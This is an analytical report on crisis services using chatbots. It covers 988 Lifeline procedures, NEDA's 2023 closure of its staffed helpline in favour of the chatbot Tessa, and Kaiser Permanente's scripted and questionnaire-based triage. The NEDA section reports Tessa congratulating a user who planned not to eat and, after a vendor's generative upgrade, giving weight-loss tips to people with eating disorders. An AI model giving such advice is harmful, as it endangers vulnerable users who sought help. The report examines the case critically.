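# Replacing crisis-line staff with chatbots: reasons, evidence and safeguards

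## What crisis services do and where chatbots enter them

A crisis line connects people in acute distress with trained staff or volunteers by phone, text or chat. Most are free, many run day and night, and none requires an appointment. The best known in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which adopted its three-digit number in July 2022. It has since received 23.3 million contacts (calls, text conversations and chats), according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

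Crisis services now use chatbots, programs that hold a conversation with a person, at several points in their work, mostly to assist the people who answer. A few organisations have gone further. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) closed its helpline in 2023 and offered a chatbot instead. At the health system Kaiser Permanente, staff and management are in dispute over automated triage, which means deciding by software how urgent a person's need is and where to send them. Judging such proposals requires first knowing what the staff do.

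### What happens in a contact

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets minimum requirements for every centre in the 988 Lifeline network, and it describes the job fairly well. Services elsewhere have their own rules but follow much the same order of events.

A phone call to 988 goes to the centre nearest the caller. If nobody there picks up, it passes to a national backup centre, whose counsellors can help but may know less about local services. KFF found that in May 2026 the share of calls answered within the caller's own state ranged from 62% in the District of Columbia to 99% in Mississippi and Rhode Island. For chats, 988 Lifeline tells new users to expect a survey of under five minutes, then a waiting screen, then a greeting from a counsellor. The survey already automates a small part of the service, and few people would object to it.

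The counsellor then builds rapport, which 988 Lifeline calls "active engagement". Without some connection, the counsellor will not get an accurate account of the danger, and the person is unlikely to agree to a plan for staying safe.

Counsellors must then ask about suicide in every conversation, whatever the person says the problem is. *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), a supplemental guide from the 988 Lifeline, contains two prompts, one about thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and the other about anything the person has done to harm themselves today. Counsellors may use their own words if they get the same information. They should ask within roughly the first five minutes, or the first five to seven messages of a text conversation, because an emergency already under way changes how the rest of the conversation should go.

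If the person reports recent suicidal thoughts, the counsellor must carry out a safety assessment covering their desire to die, their intent, their capability to act on it, and the "buffers" that hold them back, such as people they can turn to. If the person reports having harmed themselves that day, the counsellor must find out immediately whether a suicide attempt is in progress.

Most conversations do not become emergencies. The counsellor listens, asks about missing details, and helps the person calm down enough to think. Together they make a safety plan, ideally in writing, that lists the warning signs that a crisis is building, ways to cope, distractions, friends and professionals to contact, and ways to make the surroundings safer. The counsellor may also refer the person to a local crisis team or longer-term care, and offers a follow-up where it would help.

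A small number of people are at imminent risk, which the 988 Lifeline defines as being likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless somebody acts. The counsellor must try the least invasive measure that will keep the person safe, and may send emergency services without the person's agreement only as a last resort. Every centre must have a supervisor available at all hours for these decisions. After a dispatch, staff must check that the responders reached the person. A supervisor reviews each dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a less invasive approach could have worked. When a worried friend or relative makes contact, the counsellor tries to reach the person at risk directly.

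The two prompts are nearly a script already, but the steps after the answers are harder to script. For instance, the guide leaves staff to judge whether something a person has done amounts to an attempt in progress. Dispatch, referral and follow-up require action outside the conversation, so a program that only produces text cannot do them unless someone has built and staffed an escalation route, a way to pass the person to a human counsellor or an emergency service.

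### Who answers and who pays

*Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector* (Crawford, Earle and colleagues, 2026) describes a workforce that ranges from university students to trained therapists, and many services use both paid staff and volunteers. A survey completed by 159 of the 206 centres in the 988 network, reported in the managed-care journal AJMC (2026), found that centres had between one and 309 counsellors, with a mean of 34. Volunteers deliver the frontline service of Samaritans, the British suicide-prevention charity, while lines run by health plans more typically use licensed clinicians, who have legal authority to diagnose and treat.

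The mix matters to any claim about savings, since a volunteer has no salary to cut.

Crisis lines rarely charge their users, so they rely on money from governments and donors. The federal agency SAMHSA oversees and helps fund the 988 network, and local centres may also get state money (GAO, 2026). State legislatures appropriated about $535 million from general funds in 2025, according to Vibrant Emotional Health's *2025 988 state funding and appropriations report* (2026). Twelve states have also passed a telephone fee, similar to the one that funds the 911 emergency number. Colorado charges 7 cents a line each month and Delaware charges 60 cents. The federal budget request for fiscal 2027 is $534.6 million, level with the previous year, for an expected 11 million contacts, according to PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*. A centre may therefore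 depend on several funders, any of which could cut its support.

### Information lines, suicide lines and triage lines

Services called "helplines" do different jobs. An information helpline answers questions about a condition and helps callers find treatment. NEDA ran one of these, and nearly 70,000 people used it in the year before it closed, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Its volunteers had no crisis training. A NEDA official told KFF Health News that people in crisis should go to services such as 988.

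A suicide line exists for people who are suicidal, and its staff must be ready for an emergency in any conversation. But someone who is suicidal and also has an eating disorder may call an eating-disorder line instead, and the person or chatbot that answers has to notice the risk of suicide.

Members of a health plan go through its triage line to get mental health care. A licensed clinician, a clerk with a list of questions, or an online questionnaire may determine how soon they need to be seen and by whom. The typical failure is a wrong decision about urgency, such as giving a person who needs help today an appointment in six weeks. Kaiser Permanente's dispute is about this kind of triage work.

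A chatbot's good record on one type of helpline is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another. A board has little reason to trust a chatbot with someone who is thinking about suicide just because it accurately tells people how to find a dietitian.

### Rule-based and generative chatbots

A rule-based chatbot chooses from replies that people wrote in advance. The user types a message or picks from a menu, and the program shows the reply that its script assigns to that input. Tessa, the chatbot that NEDA offered, was of this type, according to its designers. Fortune (2023) reported that it had a limited number of programmed responses, meant to help people learn strategies to avoid eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped design it, said it was "not an open-ended tool".

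A clinician can read every reply in a scripted chatbot before the public does, but the script may have no suitable reply when someone writes something its writers did not foresee. In interviews for *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, volunteers at Shout, a British text line, saw some advantages for texters in using an automated agent on their service, but worried that it would be inflexible and inauthentic. One of them asked, "But what if it's outside the model?"

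A generative chatbot composes new replies with a large language model, a system trained to produce text. It can respond to almost anything in the user's own register, which makes the conversation feel far more natural. But because it writes each reply during the conversation, nobody can check its replies in advance. Clinicians can only test a sample and then monitor the chatbot in use. In *When Help Isn’t Fully Human*, an essay based partly on interviews with crisis counsellors, Neville (2025) stresses that such systems sometimes produce false or nonsensical statements, which could be deadly in this setting.

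The two types look alike in a chat window, so a proposal that mentions only "a chatbot" doesn't give a board enough information. Its first paragraph ought to state which type is planned.

### From training tool to lone chatbot

Uses of these tools form a rough ladder, according to how close the software comes to the person in distress.

At the lowest level of involvement, AI has no contact with people in crisis. Neville describes simulators on which new counsellors practise difficult conversations, and machine-learning tools that help supervisors review the quality of completed ones. A mistake by these tools may train someone badly, but a human still has ample opportunity to catch it.

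A more involved use of AI is helping with paperwork. South Korea's suicide prevention line, 109, planned to introduce a tool in November 2026 that helps counsellors write their reports. The government expects it to cut the writing from 20 minutes per session to 5, according to Asia Business Daily's *Not Missing a Single Call*. The ministry set this target before launch, so it is not yet known whether counsellors will save that much time once they have checked the drafts.

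Copilots suggest replies or information to a counsellor, who decides what to send. Empower Work, a US text line for people having trouble at work, gives its volunteers an assistant that finds resources and summarises conversations, according to *A nonprofit founder uses ChatGPT to help more workers in crisis* (2026), an account by OpenAI, which supplies the model. Other tools rewrite the counsellor's words. Researchers working with TalkLife, a peer-support app, used AI to make supporters' messages more empathetic. Koko, another peer-support platform, did something similar with the language model GPT-3 without the informed consent of the people receiving the messages, which led to a public outcry.

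Some volunteers also use copilots that management did not choose, so a service may be using AI without its managers knowing. Volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a US text-message service, told Neville that they used ChatGPT on their own initiative to proofread messages or to look up how to respond to a particular problem. One described pasting in excerpts of real conversations.

Automated triage gives software a larger role. The software scans incoming messages for words that suggest high risk and moves the people who sent them to the front of the queue. Everyone still reaches a human eventually, but the software determines who waits, and counsellors cannot easily notice someone it has wrongly placed at the back.

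At the highest level of automation, a chatbot answers alone. The South Korean city of Suwon launched such a service in September 2025 for isolated adolescents and young adults. Asia Business Daily's *Suwon City Launches AI Counseling Service 'Jump Friends' for Isolated Adolescents* reports that it provides round-the-clock counselling by generative AI and is the first such service from a local government in the country.

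Crisis services set different limits on their use of AI. Trans Lifeline does not allow AI in its support. Crisis Text Line uses it for triage and training but keeps human counsellors in every conversation.

A tool's rung on the ladder is a poor guide to whether it will augment staff or substitute for them. Augmentation means that a tool helps a human counsellor, who still conducts the conversation. Substitution means that a chatbot or automated tool does work that a person did, and the person's post or shift disappears. Suwon's chatbot is on the top rung, but the city presented it as a new service, and there is no report of anyone losing a job to it. A simple report-writing tool, by contrast, could lead to job losses. Counsellors at 109 were answering about 532 calls a day in early 2026, so if each call produces a report, saving 15 minutes on each would free around 133 hours of work a day.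 A manager could use those hours to answer more calls or cut the shifts.

South Korea chose to answer more calls. Its crisis line was receiving 1,118 a day and missing more than half of them, and the government is raising the number of counsellors from 103 to 200 as it introduces the new software.

### How often chatbots have replaced people

Full replacement appears to be very rare. In the only prominent case from 2023 to late 2026, NEDA ended its established helpline's human service and sent users to a chatbot. The Kaiser dispute concerns only one stage of the work. Smaller organisations may have replaced their staff without press coverage.

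Crisis services do lose people in large numbers, but usually for reasons other than chatbots. More than 220 counsellors lost their jobs in 2025 when the Trump administration stopped funding 988's specialised line for LGBTQ+ young people, according to their union in NABET-CWA's *Trump Administration Fires 220 CWA Crisis Counselors*. That budget decision involved no chatbot. Civil Society's *Samaritans bosses reject MPs’ last-minute call to pause closures* (2026) reports that Samaritans is closing around half of its 200 branches over the objections of some MPs, who fear that this will alienate its volunteers. Staff who hear about a chatbot during a round of cuts should find out whether it prompted the cuts or was brought in because of them.

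Nobody has good figures on the more limited uses either. Crawford and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto, call the extent of AI use in crisis lines "unknown". Their August 2026 paper is the protocol for a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a subject. They searched seven databases and found 4,685 records, leaving 3,380 to screen after they removed duplicates. They expected to finish screening by September 2026 and to have results by winter 2027. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

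The 3,380 figure counts search hits, not crisis lines that use AI, and most of the hits will probably be irrelevant. For each study it includes, the team plans to record what the tool does, whether it runs autonomously or with a human in the loop, and whether it is in development, on trial or in regular use. The team should then be able to count the tools at each stage.

Even so, the review is unlikely to produce a count of services that have replaced staff with chatbots. Crawford and colleagues exclude studies of purely rule-based systems, which is how Tessa's designers described their chatbot. They also include only primary research, so the review will miss a helpline that replaces its volunteers with a chatbot and never studies the result.

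## The NEDA helpline and the chatbot Tessa

On 31 March 2023 NEDA told the helpline's staff that their jobs would end and that it expected to move to the chatbot Tessa around 1 June. In late May Tessa gave dieting advice to people who had asked it about eating disorders, and NEDA took it offline on 30 May. The helpline still closed on 1 June, so neither service was available.

Most press coverage was about the dieting advice. NEDA's earlier decision to direct users of a staffed helpline to a short course on body image matters at least as much for anyone judging a similar proposal.

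### The helpline and its staff

NEDA had run the helpline for more than 20 years, in later years by phone, online chat and text. NEDA told WHYY that it had five to six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers at any one time, while Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* reports six paid staff, a couple of supervisors and up to 200 volunteers.

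The most reliable count of helpline staff comes from their union election, which the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, oversaw. The docket, NLRB's *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), lists five eligible voters, all "helpline associates". Supervisors could not vote. Four associates voted for the union and the fifth ballot was void, which probably explains why one associate, Abbie Harper, wrote that "all four of us" lost their jobs, while WHYY reported five layoffs. The sixth person in some accounts may have left before the vote, since turnover was rising. The volunteer totals presumably differ because the roster kept changing.

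The associates mainly trained and supervised the volunteers, Harper wrote in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?*. They also monitored every emergency on the helpline and took over the conversation if necessary. The helpline therefore relied on these few paid staff to handle escalations, and cutting their posts would have affected safety even if every volunteer had stayed.

Emergencies had become common. According to Harper, contacts rose 107% after the start of the pandemic, and those involving suicide, self-harm or child protection nearly tripled. One volunteer told WHYY about a girl who said she was 11 and suicidal, and whose parents had told her they didn't believe in eating disorders. People in crisis used the helpline even though NEDA had not intended it for them. By 2023 it could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and a reply to a message could take 6 to 11 days.

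### The union vote and the announcement

In 2022 the associates petitioned managers for adequate staffing, continuing training and opportunities for promotion. Harper stressed that they had not asked for more money. They petitioned in the summer according to Labor Notes, but in September according to the union's later statement, published by Harper (2023) in *Chatbots Can't Care Like We Do*. Around Thanksgiving they asked NEDA to recognise their union voluntarily. It refused, and they filed for an election on 4 January 2023. They won on 17 March, joining Local 1101 of the Communications Workers of America, and the NLRB certified the result on 27 March.

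On 31 March the chair of NEDA's board, Geoff Craddock, told the staff on a call that NEDA would wind down the helpline, with "a transition to Tessa" expected around 1 June. The call came 14 days after the union vote count and four days after the union's certification, which is why some reports put the dismissals two weeks after the vote and others put them four days after the staff unionised.

Managers explained the decision in an email to volunteers the same day. They wrote that NEDA now counted as a "mandated reporter", an organisation with a legal duty to report such things as child abuse, and that this had changed its training and daily work and raised its insurance premiums. Lauren Smolar, a vice president, added that volunteers could not take on that responsibility and that waits of a week or more were unacceptable. According to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help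 Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the board had decided after a three-year review. NEDA denied that the decision had anything to do with the union.

Harper called the decision "union busting, plain and simple". In a statement on 2 June, the union alleged that managers had intimidated and harassed associates for months in retaliation for signing the 2022 petition. It also argued that NEDA had put its effort into a chatbot when it could have paid for the adequate staffing and training the associates had asked for.

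These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Nobody seems to dispute that contacts had doubled or that volunteers were handling emergencies. The board could have been considering closing the helpline for years and still have chosen the timing because of the vote. If the review ran for three years, it began well before the petition, and its papers would be the best evidence for management's account.

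I think the stated reasons support closing the helpline better than they support using the chatbot. People can tell a chatbot they are suicidal as easily as they can tell a volunteer, and the organisation then has to respond. Long waits are a reason to use a chatbot only if it can provide the help people were waiting for.

No tribunal settled the question of motive. On 3 April the union filed a charge alleging unlawful dismissal and refusal to bargain (NLRB's *NEDA*, 2023). An individual filed a second charge, over discipline, on 8 May (NLRB docket for that case). The NLRB approved the withdrawal of both on 31 May. The dockets list no ruling or settlement and give no reason for the withdrawals. People drop charges because they have settled privately, have a weak case or are tired of the dispute, so the withdrawals are poor evidence for either side. On 2 June the union was still accusing NEDA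 of knowingly breaking labour law.

### What Tessa was built to do

Tessa began with a grant that NEDA gave in 2018 to Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University and C. Barr Taylor, a psychiatrist at Stanford, Gizmodo reported. Their research group already had an online prevention programme, StudentBodies. The programme worked better with a human moderator, but moderators spent over 45 minutes with participants, according to the medical news site MDedge. The researchers hoped a chatbot could provide some of the moderators' encouragement at a much lower cost. The company X2AI, later renamed Cass, provided the software.

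*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting course, Body Positive, which has an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as the thin-body ideal, social media, critical comments, exercise and bingeing. The chatbot starts the conversations in a fixed order and asks questions during each one. The researchers encouraged users to complete two conversations a week, so the course takes about a month. They wrote it for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one.

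### The randomized trial

Fitzsimmons-Craft, Taylor and their colleagues reported the trial in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They recruited 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, with a mean age of 21, and randomly assigned 352 to Tessa and 348 to a waiting list. They followed both groups for six months.

Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group, by a standardised difference (d) of 0.20 at three months and 0.19 at six. This is the gap between the groups divided by the usual spread in people's scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Overall eating disorder symptoms also fell more with Tessa at three months (d = 0.29), but the difference was no longer significant at six. The researchers found no difference in depression, anxiety or how much the women had absorbed the thin ideal.

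The most striking result was that women's odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were 2.37 times as high in the Tessa group as in the waiting-list group at three months, and 2.13 times as high at six months (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Odds ratios tend to sound larger than the change in the number of people affected. For instance, if 80% of the waiting-list group had stayed well, an odds ratio of 2.13 would imply about 89% in the Tessa group. That would still be a worthwhile benefit from a cheap month-long course.

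The abstract gives no dropout rate, and a board should look for one before relying on these numbers. If women who were doing badly were more likely to leave the Tessa group than the waiting list, the chatbot would look more effective than it was.

The waiting list is also a weak comparison. Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist who sat on NEDA's board, told MDedge that the design was "very preliminary" because it could not show how Tessa compared with other kinds of help. The researchers did not compare Tessa with a helpline, and had no reason to, since they were not proposing to replace one.

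A NEDA spokesperson also cited user ratings, telling Vice that 375 of 700 women who tested Tessa had rated it 100% helpful. If those were the 700 women in the trial, the figure is odd, because only 352 of them were in the group that received the chatbot. Women on the waiting list may have used it afterwards, or the ratings may have come from somewhere else. A board can't judge from satisfaction with a body-image course whether the chatbot can replace a counsellor.

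### Missed warning signs

Chan and colleagues published a less favorable study in January 2022, a month before NEDA put Tessa on its website. They reviewed transcripts of an early version of the chatbot, covering up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. The most common problem was that Tessa could not respond sensibly to things its scriptwriters had not expected.

Some of these failures were dangerous. The script contained a lot of general encouragement, which Tessa gave regardless of what the user had typed. When it asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user replied that they intended not to eat at all, and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. When other users wrote that they hated themselves, Tessa praised them for recognising their great qualities.

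The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and used software to judge whether a comment was positive or negative. This helped, but the new reply to the user who planned not to eat only thanked them for thinking about the question. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that this reply still did not address the problem.

Tessa also had a crisis module, which looked for keywords and referred users to a crisis hotline. It went off nine times during the study. In the one instance described in the paper, a user had written about "hurting myself" with negative conversations about their body. Tessa asked about suicidal thoughts, then got stuck in a loop until the user gave up. The researchers kept the module on in case it caught a real emergency.

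After the repairs, they reviewed another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors. That is encouraging, but the reviewers had no scoring guide and did not measure how often they agreed. They were also looking for bad replies in general, so the study does not show how often Tessa missed warning signs.

Chan and colleagues recommended reviewing transcripts regularly even after a chatbot was finished, because any later change could introduce new problems. Their reviews took at most 60 hours over six months, split among seven people, plus eight one-hour meetings, a workload that even a small charity could probably manage.

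### A prevention course in place of a helpline

NEDA first offered Tessa in February 2022, alongside the helpline. It was for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not those who appeared to have one, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). This was close to the use the researchers had tested. Closing the helpline removed the service that Tessa had run alongside, although nobody had changed Tessa's purpose.

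Many of the helpline's users already had an eating disorder, or were worried about a child or friend who did. The researchers had excluded people with eating disorders from Body Positive. As a safeguard, they had referred volunteers who screened positive to NEDA's database of treatment providers and to its helpline, which NEDA was now about to close.

Helpline users also asked questions, which Tessa handled poorly. In the transcripts that Chan and colleagues reviewed, a user asked how to follow one of Tessa's suggestions, and it replied only that it did not yet know how to answer. Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer who tried Tessa after the March email, told WHYY that it gave links unrelated to her questions. Vice's reporter wrote to it about feeling down and got no answer.

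Fischetti wondered why NEDA could not use both a chatbot, available at all hours to screen people and redirect emergencies, and humans to talk to everyone else. That would have been a more natural use of the technology, although the tested version of Tessa was not a screening tool either.

After the criticism began, NEDA maintained that it had never meant to replace the helpline, and its spokesperson told Vice that Tessa was "NOT a replacement". Yet WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) cited NEDA's statement in March that it would wind down the helpline and "begin to pivot" to Tessa. On 7 June Thompson said that NEDA had made two separate decisions and that its announcements might have led people to conflate them.

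I think NEDA was right that Tessa was a different service from the helpline, but wrong to suggest that this answered the criticism. Fitzsimmons-Craft had also said that using Tessa was entirely different from talking to somebody. But staff and volunteers heard about the closure and the chatbot in the same announcement, so they could reasonably think the chatbot was meant to make up for the closure.

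### The dieting advice

NPR reported the planned closure on 24 May, and many people went to NEDA's website to try the chatbot. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating-disorder field who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders. The reply mentioned healthy eating habits, and when she asked more questions, Tessa gave her tips on losing weight, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Such advice can worsen an eating disorder, even if it seems ordinary to other people.

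Gizmodo reported that Sarah Chase, a NEDA vice president, called Maxwell's public post "a flat out lie". After Maxwell produced screenshots, Chase apologised briefly and deleted the comments. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specialises in eating disorders, got similar advice from Tessa. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA removed the chatbot on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, and announced on Instagram that Tessa "may have given" harmful information.

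Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that users and Tessa had exchanged 25,000 messages over that holiday weekend, and that Cass had judged about 25 of them, or one in a thousand, harmful. At that rate, if each of the nearly 70,000 people who used the helpline in a year had exchanged 20 messages with Tessa, about 1,400 messages would have been harmful. The rate in ordinary use could be lower, because many of that weekend's visitors were deliberately asking about weight loss, or higher, because Cass was judging its own product.

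### How a scripted chatbot came to write its own replies

As designed, Tessa could not have written new dieting advice. Thompson explained in Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023) that if Tessa did not recognise what a user had typed, it asked them to rephrase or changed the subject. Fitzsimmons-Craft told Michigan Public that her team chose this design because AI was not ready for these users.

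Cass changed this in 2022. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public that a "systems upgrade" had added an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to compose replies. This would explain why the trouble surfaced in late May, when visitors were asking open questions, which the new feature handled. Someone working through the eight conversations would mostly have received the script.

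NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA knew of the change. Rauws said that it was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson said that NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed Cass to update its software without asking. NEDA paid nothing for the service, which may have made it less inclined to supervise Cass closely. As late as May 2023, NEDA staff were assuring journalists that Tessa could not go off script.

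Rauws defended the upgrade to The Wall Street Journal, saying that the feature drew only on authoritative sources, that its answers carried disclaimers, and that Cass fixed flaws in less than an hour when users pointed them out. That last safeguard depends on users noticing and reporting bad advice, and someone who already believes they ought to lose weight may not see anything wrong with it. Fitzsimmons-Craft, whose team had reviewed the transcripts every month during development, was no longer involved in developing Tessa.

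NEDA had also received warnings. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, sent it screenshots in which Tessa encouraged her to swap "unhealthy" snacks for healthy ones. NEDA forwarded them, and the wording soon disappeared. Thompson nevertheless told The Wall Street Journal that 5,200 people had used Tessa before the holiday weekend without complaints to NEDA. Rauws described another incident, in early 2023, involving the generative feature. He said NEDA had reported it to Cass, but Thompson did not know what he was referring to. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen a reply from the generative feature months before the chief executive learned that the feature existed.

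The snack advice is a warning about scripted chatbots too. Rauws said that it came from prewritten text and had nothing to do with generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Both accounts could be true, because Chan and colleagues mention that Tessa had access to ready-made modules from Cass's wider platform, so Cass may have written the text. A clinician can check every reply in a scripted chatbot only if the supplier hands over the whole script, including the parts written for other customers.

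### What NEDA offers now

Thompson said in June 2023 that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the university researchers had revalidated all its content. It does not appear to have returned. In October 2026 the menu on NEDA's website listed a screening questionnaire, a treatment finder and a resource centre, but no chatbot or helpline.

People who want to talk to someone have to contact other organisations. NEDA's *Get Help* page, which replaced its helpline listing, gives the numbers of other eating-disorder helplines, two of which list weekday hours only, and directs people in crisis to 988 or Crisis Text Line. NEDA says more than 110,000 people completed the screening questionnaire in 2024. That is more than used the helpline in its last full year, but a questionnaire is much less help than a helpline to a frightened 11-year-old.

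Researchers are still studying scripted chatbots for this purpose. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, 2026) reports a survey of 230 users of a chatbot that offers education and short exercises. They rated it highly, and users who completed surveys before and after an exercise reported changes in mood and body image. The respondents chose to take part and there was no comparison group, so the study cannot establish that the chatbot caused any lasting improvement. Tessa's research team plans to adapt its course for 13- to 17-year-olds at risk, according to the trial listing on TrialX. The trial will again exclude anyone who screens as having an eating disorder.

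## Kaiser Permanente, Rogers and the dispute over automated triage

Unlike NEDA, which ended a whole service, Kaiser Permanente changed one step of its service, triage. In Northern California, clerical staff and an online questionnaire now do much of the triage that licensed therapists used to do. Kaiser is one of the largest non-profit health plans in the United States, and it both insures and treats its 12.9 million members, so its triage can determine whether a member sees a therapist at all.

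Most public information about the change comes from the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), which represents about 2,400 psychologists, social workers and other mental health professionals at Kaiser in the region. The union sent two complaints to California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans. The first, NUHW (2025), is about the telephone line, and the second, NUHW (2026), is mainly about the questionnaire. The union is fighting Kaiser over a new contract, so it has a motive to make the system look as bad as possible. But it attached photographs of the scripts and screenshots of the questionnaire, and Kaiser's statements confirm that it uses both clerical staff and the questionnaire.

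### From clinicians to a script

Until the end of 2023, a member who phoned about a mental health problem spoke to a licensed therapist trained in triage. The call usually took 10 to 15 minutes. The therapist took a brief history, asked about self-harm and harm to others, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose the next step, which could be the emergency room, an urgent appointment within 48 hours or a routine one within 10 business days. New triage therapists spent four weeks observing an experienced colleague, and NUHW says they generally needed a year to become fully competent.

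In January 2024 Kaiser began sending these calls to a central call centre, where telephone service representatives answer them from home. The job requires a high school diploma. The representatives read from a branching script of one to four questions, and a call typically lasts less than three minutes. If a caller reports thoughts of harming themselves or someone else, the representative transfers them to a regional centre staffed by licensed clinicians. Other callers get an intake appointment, a health class, a place on a Kaiser programme or a referral to an outside therapy company. Since April 2025 the representatives have also booked urgent appointments. According to NUHW, no clinician reviews their decisions.

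A person who follows a script on the phone, with little training for answers that don't fit it, works much like a rule-based chatbot. A proposal to replace clinicians can therefore raise most of the problems in this field even if it doesn't involve a chatbot.

The 2025 complaint describes a new patient who called Kaiser about a week after attempting suicide. The adult script included a question about thoughts of harming oneself or others, currently or in the past five days. The patient answered no, and the representative booked a routine appointment. When the patient arrived more than a week later, the therapist found active suicidal thoughts and arranged an involuntary 72-hour psychiatric hold within minutes.

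NUHW blames the five-day window, which its therapists say no research supports. The 988 Lifeline's prompts also cover only the past few days, so a counsellor who relied on them alone could have missed this attempt too. But a 988 counsellor would have kept talking to the patient, and a triage therapist would have taken a history. Kaiser's script for parents includes a question about whether their child has hurt themselves in the past two weeks, but the adult script, as NUHW describes it, covers only thoughts, not actions. A question about recent attempts might have revealed this one, even with a clerk on the phone.

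The case does not show how often the new system misses people or how often the old one did. Kaiser could presumably work this out from its records by counting the patients each system classed as routine who then needed emergency care before their first appointment. Neither Kaiser nor NUHW appears to have published such a comparison.

### The online questionnaire

Kaiser introduced its online route in late 2023, shortly before it changed the telephone line. Members log in to Kaiser's website, open the "E-Visit" page and choose from a list of health concerns that includes "Anxiety and Depression". The first page says the tool is for non-urgent concerns. It directs users to call 911 or go to a hospital in an emergency, and to call their local clinic if they have thoughts of harming themselves, extreme mood changes or psychotic symptoms.

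Users then answer up to 15 multiple-choice questions about the past two weeks. Eight come from the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and seven from the GAD-7, its counterpart for anxiety. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Conventional cutoffs divide the total into minimal, mild, moderate and severe symptoms. A recommendation appears within seconds of the last answer.

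Someone on the union's side completed the questionnaire four times between April and June 2026, once for each level of severity, to see how the recommendations varied.

| Date (2026) | Depression score (maximum 24) | Anxiety score (maximum 21) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 1 | 1 | Stress-management support, self-care apps or health classes; the user may also contact the local clinic |
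| 1 June | 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 23 April | 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 5 June | 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy at Kaiser |

The 5 June scores are the highest possible, so the tester must have chosen "nearly every day" for every question. The screen offered two ways to book a first appointment but did not show how soon it would be. NUHW points out that someone this unwell may need an urgent appointment or emergency care. Such scores would normally prompt a clinician to find out whether the person is in danger, though they do not prove it.

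Entering mild or moderate symptoms led to the same offer, Meru. *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) describes it as a 12-week programme of short videos and activities with up to four sessions with a licensed therapist. That may suit many people with mild symptoms, but it provides much less time with a therapist than weekly therapy, and the user with moderate symptoms saw no other treatment option.

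In the minimal entry, the questionnaire ended after its first four questions, which cover low mood, loss of interest, nervousness and worry. A patient who plays down all four, as NUHW's therapists say people with depression often do, would presumably never see the questions about sleep, appetite or feeling like a failure. NUHW exaggerates in saying Kaiser "denied" this user therapy, since the user also saw a suggestion to contact the clinic.

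Kaiser left out the PHQ-9's ninth question, which is about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Researchers often use an eight-question version in surveys, partly because nobody would be available to respond to a worrying answer, but that is a poor reason for a health plan with a regional triage centre to omit the question. Kaiser relies instead on the notice on the first page, so a suicidal patient has to recognise that the tool is not for them, stop and make a phone call.

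The union's test is good evidence that the referrals depended on the answers and appeared too quickly for a clinician to have read them first. It is also good evidence that none of the four users saw a question about suicide, and that the worst possible scores did not lead to an offer of urgent care. One careful entry is almost as informative as many for establishing facts like these, because a fixed questionnaire should respond the same way to the same answers.

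Four entries can't show how many real patients the tool sends to the wrong place, or whether any came to harm. They also don't show what happens next, because a clinician may read the answers later or call the patient. The union tested only matching levels of depression and anxiety, so the result for someone with severe depression and little anxiety is unknown. The union's claim that Kaiser "requires" members to use the questionnaire is hard to reconcile with its own account of the telephone line.

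### Kaiser's denials

Kaiser spokesperson Lena Howland told CalMatters that the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, and that licensed professionals still make those decisions. She gave no further details of the technology (*Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026). Kaiser also says the questionnaire is an extra route to care and every screen shows a number for reaching a live person.

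Kaiser's first denial may be true, since a program doesn't need AI to add up 15 answers and compare the total with a cutoff. But it doesn't address the union's main objection, that no licensed person makes the referral, which would apply equally to a paper form. NUHW has confused the issue by using "A.I." in its campaign for everything from scoring rules to software that records therapy sessions, which lets Kaiser deny the claim that is easiest to deny.

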